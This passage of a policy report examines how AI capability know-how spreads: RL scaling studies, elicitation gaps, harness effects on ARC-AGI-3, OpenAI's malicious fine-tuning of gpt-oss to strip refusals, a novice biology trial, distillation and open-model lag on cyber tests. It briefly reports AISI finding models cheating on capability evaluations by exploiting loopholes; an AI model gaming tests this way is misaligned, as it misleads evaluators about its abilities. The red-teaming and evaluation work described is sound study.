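R1 showed that the basic method worked, but developers still had to guess which of dozens of variations would keep working with more compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, replaced some of the guesswork with measurement. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour) comparing design choices, and found that results followed an S-shaped curve. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives their formula:

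r_C = r_0 + (A − r_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here r_C is the reward after training with compute C, r_0 is the starting reward, A is the reward ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. The formula separates methods that learn quickly from methods that eventually reach a higher reward.

Two invented recipes, both starting at 0.2 with B = 1, show why this matters. Recipe X has a ceiling of 0.7 and makes half its gain by 10,000 GPU-hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 0.6 and makes half its gain by 3,000. At 10,000 GPU-hours, Y leads by 0.51 to 0.45, and a developer who stopped there would choose it. At 90,000 GPU-hours, X leads by 0.65 to 0.59. That Y falls behind is the kind of secret developers used to need a large cluster to discover.

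Khatri and colleagues showed that developers can often predict this. They fitted curves to the early part of their runs, and the predictions closely matched the results when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and published it. They also found that a larger model could overtake the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute, so a developer with a weak base model remains at a disadvantage even with the same recipe.

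At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the whole study would cost about $800,000, which a mid-sized company could afford. Universities do similar work. Carnegie Mellon supplied part of the computing for *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), a study of how best to divide an RL budget among attempts. Such research makes a private list of failed methods less valuable, because outsiders can test methods cheaply and discard those whose performance is likely to level off. But Khatri and colleagues used a mathematics competition to check how well their results carried over, and a program can mark each answer in such a competition immediately. Nobody has yet shown that the same curves predict success on jobs that take an agent several hours.

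### What open-weight developers now publish

Moonshot and Zhipu, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, describe much the same ingredients as Xiaomi and DeepSeek. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes generating agent tasks on a large scale and training the model in real and artificial environments. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) adds a system that splits a job among many agents working in parallel. Moonshot promised a further report on training when it announced the much larger K3 on its website (Kimi, 2026). Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) describes RL that lets a model learn continuously from long tasks. Zhipu also adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, so at least some of the engineering does not depend on American hardware.

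Xiaomi and DeepSeek give particularly full accounts of agent training, but both leave gaps.

| Part of the recipe | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2.6 | DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | Explains how it builds and tests them, and releases about 7,000 tasks, but doesn't say how many it used itself | Explains how teams of agents build, attempt and repair tasks, but doesn't say how many they made |
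| Rewards | Gives formulas for grading and for discouraging long answers, but not all the settings | Gives the formula for discouraging long answers and describes its checks on tasks |
| Training system | Releases a training framework and simple harnesses | Describes how it runs and isolates millions of sandboxes |
| RL compute | $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller | Shows scores rising with more training, but gives no cost |

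Xiaomi's $2.6 million is low enough to suggest that a mid-sized company could do the same, but it doesn't cover all the costs. Running the attempts accounts for 43.8% of it, updating the model for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%. These shares add up to 100%, so the figure excludes building the environments. It also excludes pre-training a model with about a trillion parameters.

Xiaomi's own scores suggest that much of the improvement came before RL. Its previous large model scored 19.0% on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks. The new one scored 58.4% when RL began and 72.6% when it ended. Before RL, Xiaomi trained it on a large dataset that included records of agents working on coding, research and other tasks. Xiaomi calls these records realistic and diverse but doesn't say which agents produced them. If stronger models produced them, a company without access to such models might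 follow the published RL recipe exactly and still get a much worse result.

### Whether the barrier has gone

This record could mean that published recipes have removed most of the barrier to building capable agents. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of DeepSWE tasks, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes another open model that beats one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on a test of long tasks with many tools. If companies without OpenAI's recipe can match its released agents on common tests, lacking the recipe can't be much of an obstacle.

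Xiaomi's release also helps developers with far less money. Xiaomi took a public model with 9 billion parameters, trained it on outputs from its own larger model, then applied RL using the tasks it had released. The model's score on an internal test of reproducing software flaws rose from 5.7% to 31.3% after the first stage and to 47.0% after RL, which used about 1,000 released security tasks. The test tasks resembled the training tasks, so the gain may be smaller on real networks. But another company can now repeat the RL stage without inventing its own tasks or checks.

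The alternative reading is that ideas spread within months while environments and compute keep the leaders ahead. Harder tests provide some support for it.

| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, long software tasks | 71.9 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, difficult computer work | 34.9 | 49.0 | 39.9 |
| ExploitGym, developing attacks from flaws | 17.8 | 22.1 | 30.3 |
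| ExploitBench, progress through the stages of an attack | 47.9 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Xiaomi reported these scores itself. They show it close to the leading companies in ordinary software work but far behind in developing cyberattacks, the dangerous capability that these tests measure most directly. The leading companies may have better environments for training models on cyberattacks, or they may have used more compute on that training.

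The gap could also come from differences in what models learn in pre-training. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash still trails on scientific agent tasks that need expert knowledge, and *K2-Horizon* reports its largest gap in expert-level science. An RL recipe can't reward a model for using a fact it never learned and can't find during the task. If missing knowledge explains most of the gap, guarding the recipe would do little to keep the leaders ahead.

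A controlled replication would help separate these explanations. A mid-sized team could take an open base model and Xiaomi's published framework, use no outputs from stronger models, and train on a fixed budget. It could then test the agent on long tasks that no developer had seen. If the agent came close to the leading ones, the published recipe would be enough. If it fell well short, the team could repeat the training with ten times as many environments, then with ten times as much compute, and finally with a stronger base model. Whichever change closed most of the gap would show what the leaders have that others lack. The published comparisons can't isolate the cause because each company changed its model, data and training system together.

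It would also help to know how much of the leaders' advantage other companies can buy. Xiaomi supplemented its own tasks with data from licensed vendors. If vendors sell good environments to anyone who can pay, the barrier is cost more than secrecy, and better security at OpenAI or Anthropic would not keep rivals from getting those environments. If the best ones depend on private records of how customers use a company's agents, they will be much harder to reproduce.

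On present evidence, general RL methods for agents are already too widely known for secrecy to slow a competent company much. The remaining secrets most worth guarding are probably environments and automatic checks for particular dangerous skills, especially the later stages of a cyberattack, where published models are still well behind. These are large enough to protect with ordinary access controls, unlike a router design that can be described in a sentence. A developer could share its algorithms and still keep those environments and checks private, and a government worried about proliferation could ask open-weight developers to withhold their attack tasks even when they publish everything else.

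## What elicitation know-how adds to a model that is already available

An RL recipe is useful only to someone who can afford to train with it, whereas elicitation works on a model that somebody else has already paid to train. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance under ordinary use and under skilled use. If a model solves 20% of a set of tasks for someone who just types in the question, and 50% for an expert who gives it tools and many attempts, the gap on those tasks is 30 percentage points.

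The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, such as writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and using software that has copies of the model criticise one another's work. None of these requires a data centre, so a small group with the skill can apply them to a model it has downloaded. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply the techniques, their computing power, and the subject knowledge they need to write good prompts and judge the answers.

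Evaluators need the same know-how, because a tester who elicits badly will underestimate what the model can do. If a developer relies on that test and publishes the weights, it can't withdraw them when somebody else later elicits more capability from the model.

Much published research gives little idea of how hard the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the particular models tested. Small handicaps can also compound. If nine separate settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the tester sees only 39% of it (0.9 to the ninth power).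 Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real settings interact and can partly offset one another.

### Gains measured in training compute

A technique that adds ten points to a maths score is hard to compare with one that adds ten points to a coding score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a technique raises the test score of a model trained with compute C. If a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the higher score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means the technique improves performance on that test as much as training with five times the compute.

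The estimates of how much each technique adds come from other people's experiments. Often these results give only a lower limit, because they show a small model with the technique beating a larger model without it. On one set of maths problems, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 answers to each question, and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the most promising. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the technique improved results by at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute.

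| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10x |
| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A harness that searches among possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80x |
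| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a fine-tuned copy | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. They cited an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. For a published model of that size, 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. If better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, a gain of 5 equals about a year and a half of that progress.

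These gains apply only to particular tests, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model generally. Where no direct comparison was available, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. For one maths benchmark, this assumption gave an estimated gain of 1.2 million. They acknowledged that some such estimates seemed implausibly high, and they did not know how much combining several techniques would add or how the gains would change with larger models.

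The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since built several of the techniques into their models. In 2023 a user had to know to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but a reasoning model does it unprompted. This shrinks the part of the gap that depends on the user's skill, though a new technique can widen it again. Davidson and colleagues suggested allowing for future techniques with a "safety buffer", in which protective measures take effect at a capability level below the one considered dangerous.

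### One model, two harnesses

The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people, so it isn't a simple pass rate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each test run for six levels of reasoning effort.

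| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
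| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The harnesses differed in what information the model retained. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can keep using earlier work.

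OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why this matters. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

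The two headline scores for Astra come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is 36 points at the maximum setting and about 80 points at the low one, so the elicitation gap varies even for one model on one benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so part of the improvement these outlets credited to the newer model came from the software around it.

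The 37-point gain from a better harness is not a reliable guide to the gain on other tasks. Success in these games depends on remembering what was learned over a long series of moves, and the Standard harness removed a form of memory that OpenAI trains its models to use. Restoring that memory would help little on a task that a model can complete in a single answer. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Because the score with the better harness was close to 100%, the games also could not measure how much more it might have added.

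The result is even weaker evidence about secrets, because OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and recommends them to outside developers, so anyone can learn about them from its website. Harnesses built by others may perform as well. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source harness, claims to have raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, though the two scores may come from different sets of games.

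Astra could also build some of the harness itself. In another setup, ARC Prize let it run its own code, and it wrote search programs, planners and models of each game as it played. If models become good at building their own harnesses, an unskilled user will get some of the benefit of an expert-built one.

### How much of the gap is money

Some of the gap comes from how many tokens a user lets the model use on each attempt. AISI tested seven model versions, dating from August 2024 to February 2026, on simulated cyberattacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and doing so required no special technical skill from the person running the model. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

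Newer models made a bigger difference than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A group that could only download models would therefore probably gain more from the next good open-weight release than from spending ten times as much on running an old one.

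An evaluator can miss dangerous skills if the model's token budget is too small. In AISI's collection of narrower cybersecurity tests, the model solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also measures how long a cyber task models can complete, using a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It says that this understates what recent models can do, but that without the cap they would succeed too often for it to calculate a limit.

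AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If T is the budget, s₀ the success rate at a starting budget T₀, and b the gain from each doubling, then

s = s₀ + b log₂(T/T₀)

If each doubling of tokens adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, raising it from 20% to 50% takes six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens. This relationship is approximate, and AISI's samples were too small to measure the success rates precisely.

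Attempts that use many tokens strain evaluators' budgets more than attackers'. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $500, which a criminal group could easily afford for one valuable target. An evaluator who wanted ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would have to spend $1 million, and then spend it again for the next model. A group with modest means may therefore use more tokens on its one target than any evaluator used on a similar task.

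Greater elicitation effort can also make a model appear more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model given more time and tools may find a loophole in the test instead of completing the task. Evaluators therefore need to read the records of successful attempts before treating a higher score as evidence of a larger elicitation gap.

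### How much OpenAI's own specialists could add

Most of these gains came from published techniques or larger budgets, so they don't show what a secret method would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing this. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, its researchers used the company's most effective internal reinforcement learning methods to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

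They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing. This adversary could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The description fits a mid-sized company or a well-funded state programme better than a few people renting a chip.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in each field and gave it suitable tools. They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

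In biology, the training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the fine-tuned model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own tests, by one point, and remained below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it on average did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than the DeepSeek model with web browsing.

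In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose, but by too little to rule out chance. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on successful examples and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four points. The model mostly failed at general agent skills, such as managing its time and using tools, which OpenAI had already trained extensively.

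By one estimate, the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws. On a live network, so many failures would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI was judging its own product, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge ways they might have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were fairly small, their harnesses were simple, and they did no additional pre-training. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

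The study suggests that even a leading company's private methods may add little to a model that the same company has already trained well. A model with less post-training may improve more, as Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model did. The gpt-oss results date from August 2025, and a stronger open-weight model might already have the general agent skills that gpt-oss lacked. Specialised training could then make more difference. Wallace and colleagues warn that successive releases could gradually reach dangerous levels even if each one adds little to the models already available.

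### What novices got from the models

A novice with an ordinary chat window is at the opposite extreme from the adversary OpenAI imagined. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

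The main measure was whether people completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference. But the trial was much less sensitive than planned. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

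Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, though chance could explain the difference. People with models also got further through most of the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the data after the trial and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

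The novices had only four hours of training in how to use models. In the group with models, 40% of people never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. People in this group could get step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but had trouble with a task that required the model to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. The models often made mistakes on this task, and a novice may not know enough to notice them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

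This could mean that the models had abilities the novices failed to draw out, or that the models lacked the practical laboratory knowledge to begin with. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because Hong and colleagues randomly assigned access to models, not skill in using them. They found that participants who used more tokens did no better at cell culture, but token use is a poor measure of prompting skill. Measuring the value of skill would require at least one more group, using the same models in a harness built by experts. If that group did much better than the group with an ordinary chat window, the difference would be the elicitation gap in real laboratory work.

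Hong and colleagues say that the trial shouldn't be treated as a worst-case estimate, since models and users are both improving and better tools may come. It does show that a model can score well on written biology tests without making a beginner competent in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about hacking, where a user with little expertise can often let an agent keep trying until an automatic check confirms success. In a laboratory, the user has to judge the advice and carry it out by hand.

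Not every user needs this skill, because one expert can build a harness or fine-tune a model and publish the result for thousands of others. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already released versions of many open-weight models that no longer refuse requests. For novices, the danger may depend more on whether someone more capable has already done the work than on how well they write prompts.

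### Whether publishing evaluation methods helps attackers

An evaluator who describes how to get the most from a model also informs anyone who wants to misuse it. Wallace and colleagues considered this risk, published only a general account of their training, and withheld the fine-tuned weights. They judged that the benefit of being open about their approach outweighed the help it gave attackers. Before Hong and colleagues published their trial, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board.

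AISI has published its checklist for elicitation experiments and wants evaluators to share methods and results "responsibly". Much of the checklist is about how to run sound experiments, such as choosing a proper baseline and running a pilot study. This advice is of little use to a criminal, who wants the attack to work and doesn't care which part of the method made it work.

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about any publication have different answers for different parts of an evaluation. General advice to retain a model's reasoning, provide tools or allow a larger budget is already in developers' documentation. Repeating that advice tells attackers almost nothing new and can stop an evaluator from badly underrating a model. But a working attack harness, a fine-tuned model or a set of specialised training tasks would give a small group the skill it lacks.

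Whether to publish failed experiments is harder to judge. When OpenAI reported that several techniques had barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, it saved both other evaluators and attackers from repeating the work. The risk was small because the report pointed to no better approach. It would be larger if an evaluator listed nine failures next to a tenth technique that had doubled the model's success rate. The evaluator could instead publish the size of the improvement and the budget it took, and share the technique privately.

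Most published evaluations could include far more detail about their methods without helping attackers. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting how researchers tested a model. Stating the model's version, the test date and whether reasoning was on would help readers tell a weak model from a weak test, and would teach an attacker nothing about how to cause harm.

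## How know-how gets out and how long an advantage lasts

Evaluators can decide what to publish, but a lot of know-how gets out without its owner's consent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an attacker could obtain an algorithmic insight. Rivals can also lawfully learn or reproduce what a company knows. The table groups the attacks and the lawful methods into six channels.

| Channel | What it mostly carries | Can secrecy close it? |
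|---|---|---|
| Publication | Ideas, formulas and accounts of what failed | Only for the company's own papers |
| Staff moves | Practical skill, short ideas and memories of failed experiments | No, but it can limit what each person knows |
| Inference from a product | Proof that something works, and sometimes its general design | Partly |
| Distillation | Capability, with little of the method | Partly, unless the company sells no access |
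| Theft | Anything stored or spoken, including code and practice tasks | Partly, at a rising cost |
| Independent discovery | Mostly methods that are cheap to test | No, though it can deny others useful hints |

### People, products and thieves

A company can stop its own researchers from publishing a method, but the method is no longer secret once a competitor publishes an equivalent one. OpenAI withheld the recipe for o1, but DeepSeek then published a description of R1.

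People who change jobs take with them the know-how that is hardest to write down. An engineer who takes no files still remembers which experiments failed and what a training run looks like shortly before it breaks down. Trade-secret law bars her from using her old employer's secrets but not her general skills, and the two are hard to separate. California, home to many leading AI companies, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can pay people to stay or divide a recipe among teams, but those who leave still remember what they learned.

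Employees can also leak know-how without leaving their jobs. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest class of attacker could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as employees saying too much in casual conversation or at conferences.

Competitors learn from a product that something is possible, and they learn more if the model's weights are published. Anyone who downloads the model can see how many layers it has and how it divides work among its experts, but not which practice tasks its developer used or which designs the developer rejected. Competitors can therefore infer a model's architecture much better than its RL recipe.

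Theft can transfer almost any know-how, including material too long to memorize. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner had cited two years earlier, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied thousands of pages to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one training machine. The jury didn't have to decide whether the theft had helped any Chinese developer train a better model, so the verdict doesn't show how valuable the stolen material was.

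### What distillation passes on

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that learns from its answers is the student. If x is a question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, and the sum covers every token in the answer. L is small if the student would probably have written the same thing. The calculation uses the teacher's answers but not how the teacher was trained to produce them, so the student can acquire a skill while its developer learns little about how to create it from scratch.

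Distillation also avoids much of the expense of reinforcement learning, in which a very long attempt may produce only a single pass-or-fail result. A transcript of a successful attempt gives the student model something to imitate at every token. The teacher's developer has already paid for the practice environments, the automatic checks and the failed attempts.

A developer that relies on distillation alone has to wait for each new teacher model to go on sale, then collect its answers and train the student on them. But the developer can also use the student as the starting point for its own RL, which makes further progress less dependent on the teacher.

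In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Its announcement described more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might easily make. Anthropic said some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria to supply rewards for another model's RL. If so, Claude would have replaced part of the training recipe without revealing how to build a good grader. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and outsiders can't check its figures because it did not publish the account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the other companies' models improved.

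The value of such distillation is disputed. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, which says that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic replies that this was true until a few months earlier but is no longer always true, and cites as a counterexample the cyber skills of GLM-5.1, a model from Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China).

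Similar performance doesn't prove distillation either. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. When the next version came out, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argued that distillation was not the main reason Chinese laboratories were keeping pace. Outsiders can't determine how much distillation contributed to either model without seeing the training data.

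Companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, looking for groups of accounts that act together, and hiding a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. To prevent it completely, a company would have to stop selling access to the model and lose the income that pays for the next one.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers can't observe how long rivals take to learn a secret, so they usually measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI has done this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, uses hacking tasks. The most recent estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* from October 2026, uses a version of the ECI that measures cyber skills.

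| Source | What it compares | Models or period covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
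| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open and closed models, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure is an average of daily lags. To calculate the lag for a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open model available and counts back to the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of the comparisons. This standard is generous, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

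Whether an open model has caught up with a closed one can depend on the standard used. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has a central estimate of 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has one of 153.5. On central estimates, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up. But the range for each score is about ten points wide, so the two models may well be equally capable.

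The gap also looks larger in points than in months. It averaged 8 points in early 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch says its estimate may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, so the index can miss the most capable ones.

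AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks and ten at the simulated 32-step network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, and on the long attack it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has fewer of them, and can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

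These results cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. An open model that is four months behind closed models on cyber tasks could be level with them in biology, or a year behind.

Price can matter as much as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the attack about 70 times with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one run with Claude.

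Government testers broadly agree that the open models are behind. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the open-weight model most capable at cyber tasks when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reached a similar conclusion about Moonshot's model.

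The tests behind the table's cyber figures are too different to show that the gap narrowed by July and then widened by October. Epoch AI's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks on software flaws), while AISI uses its own tasks. Still, a wider gap would not be surprising. Epoch found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, and AISI had warned that its July results didn't show whether open models would match that jump as quickly as they had matched earlier ones.

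The lag can disappear for one skill while remaining large for a closely related one. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

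Researchers can also measure the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross some threshold. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. About five months after Anthropic announced that model, they reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Crossing the same threshold doesn't make the two models equally good, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see a free competitor. But the date when attackers can first do something may be more useful to someone planning defences than an average score.

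Even a lag of a few months can make a large practical difference. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) describes an AISI test on a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The report includes no open-weight model, so it provides no new estimate of how far those models lag, but it shows that models can go from consistently failing a task to consistently completing it within one generation.

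### Why a lag between models is not a lag in know-how

A company can know everything its rival knows and still have a worse model because it has fewer chips. Suppose it has the same methods as the leader but a quarter of the compute. If we use that fourfold difference in the delay formula in place of the value of a secret, the company would trail by about nine months if methods improved sixfold a year, or about five and a half months if they improved twentyfold. Most of the lags in the table are similar, so a shortage of chips could account for them even if no secrets were involved.

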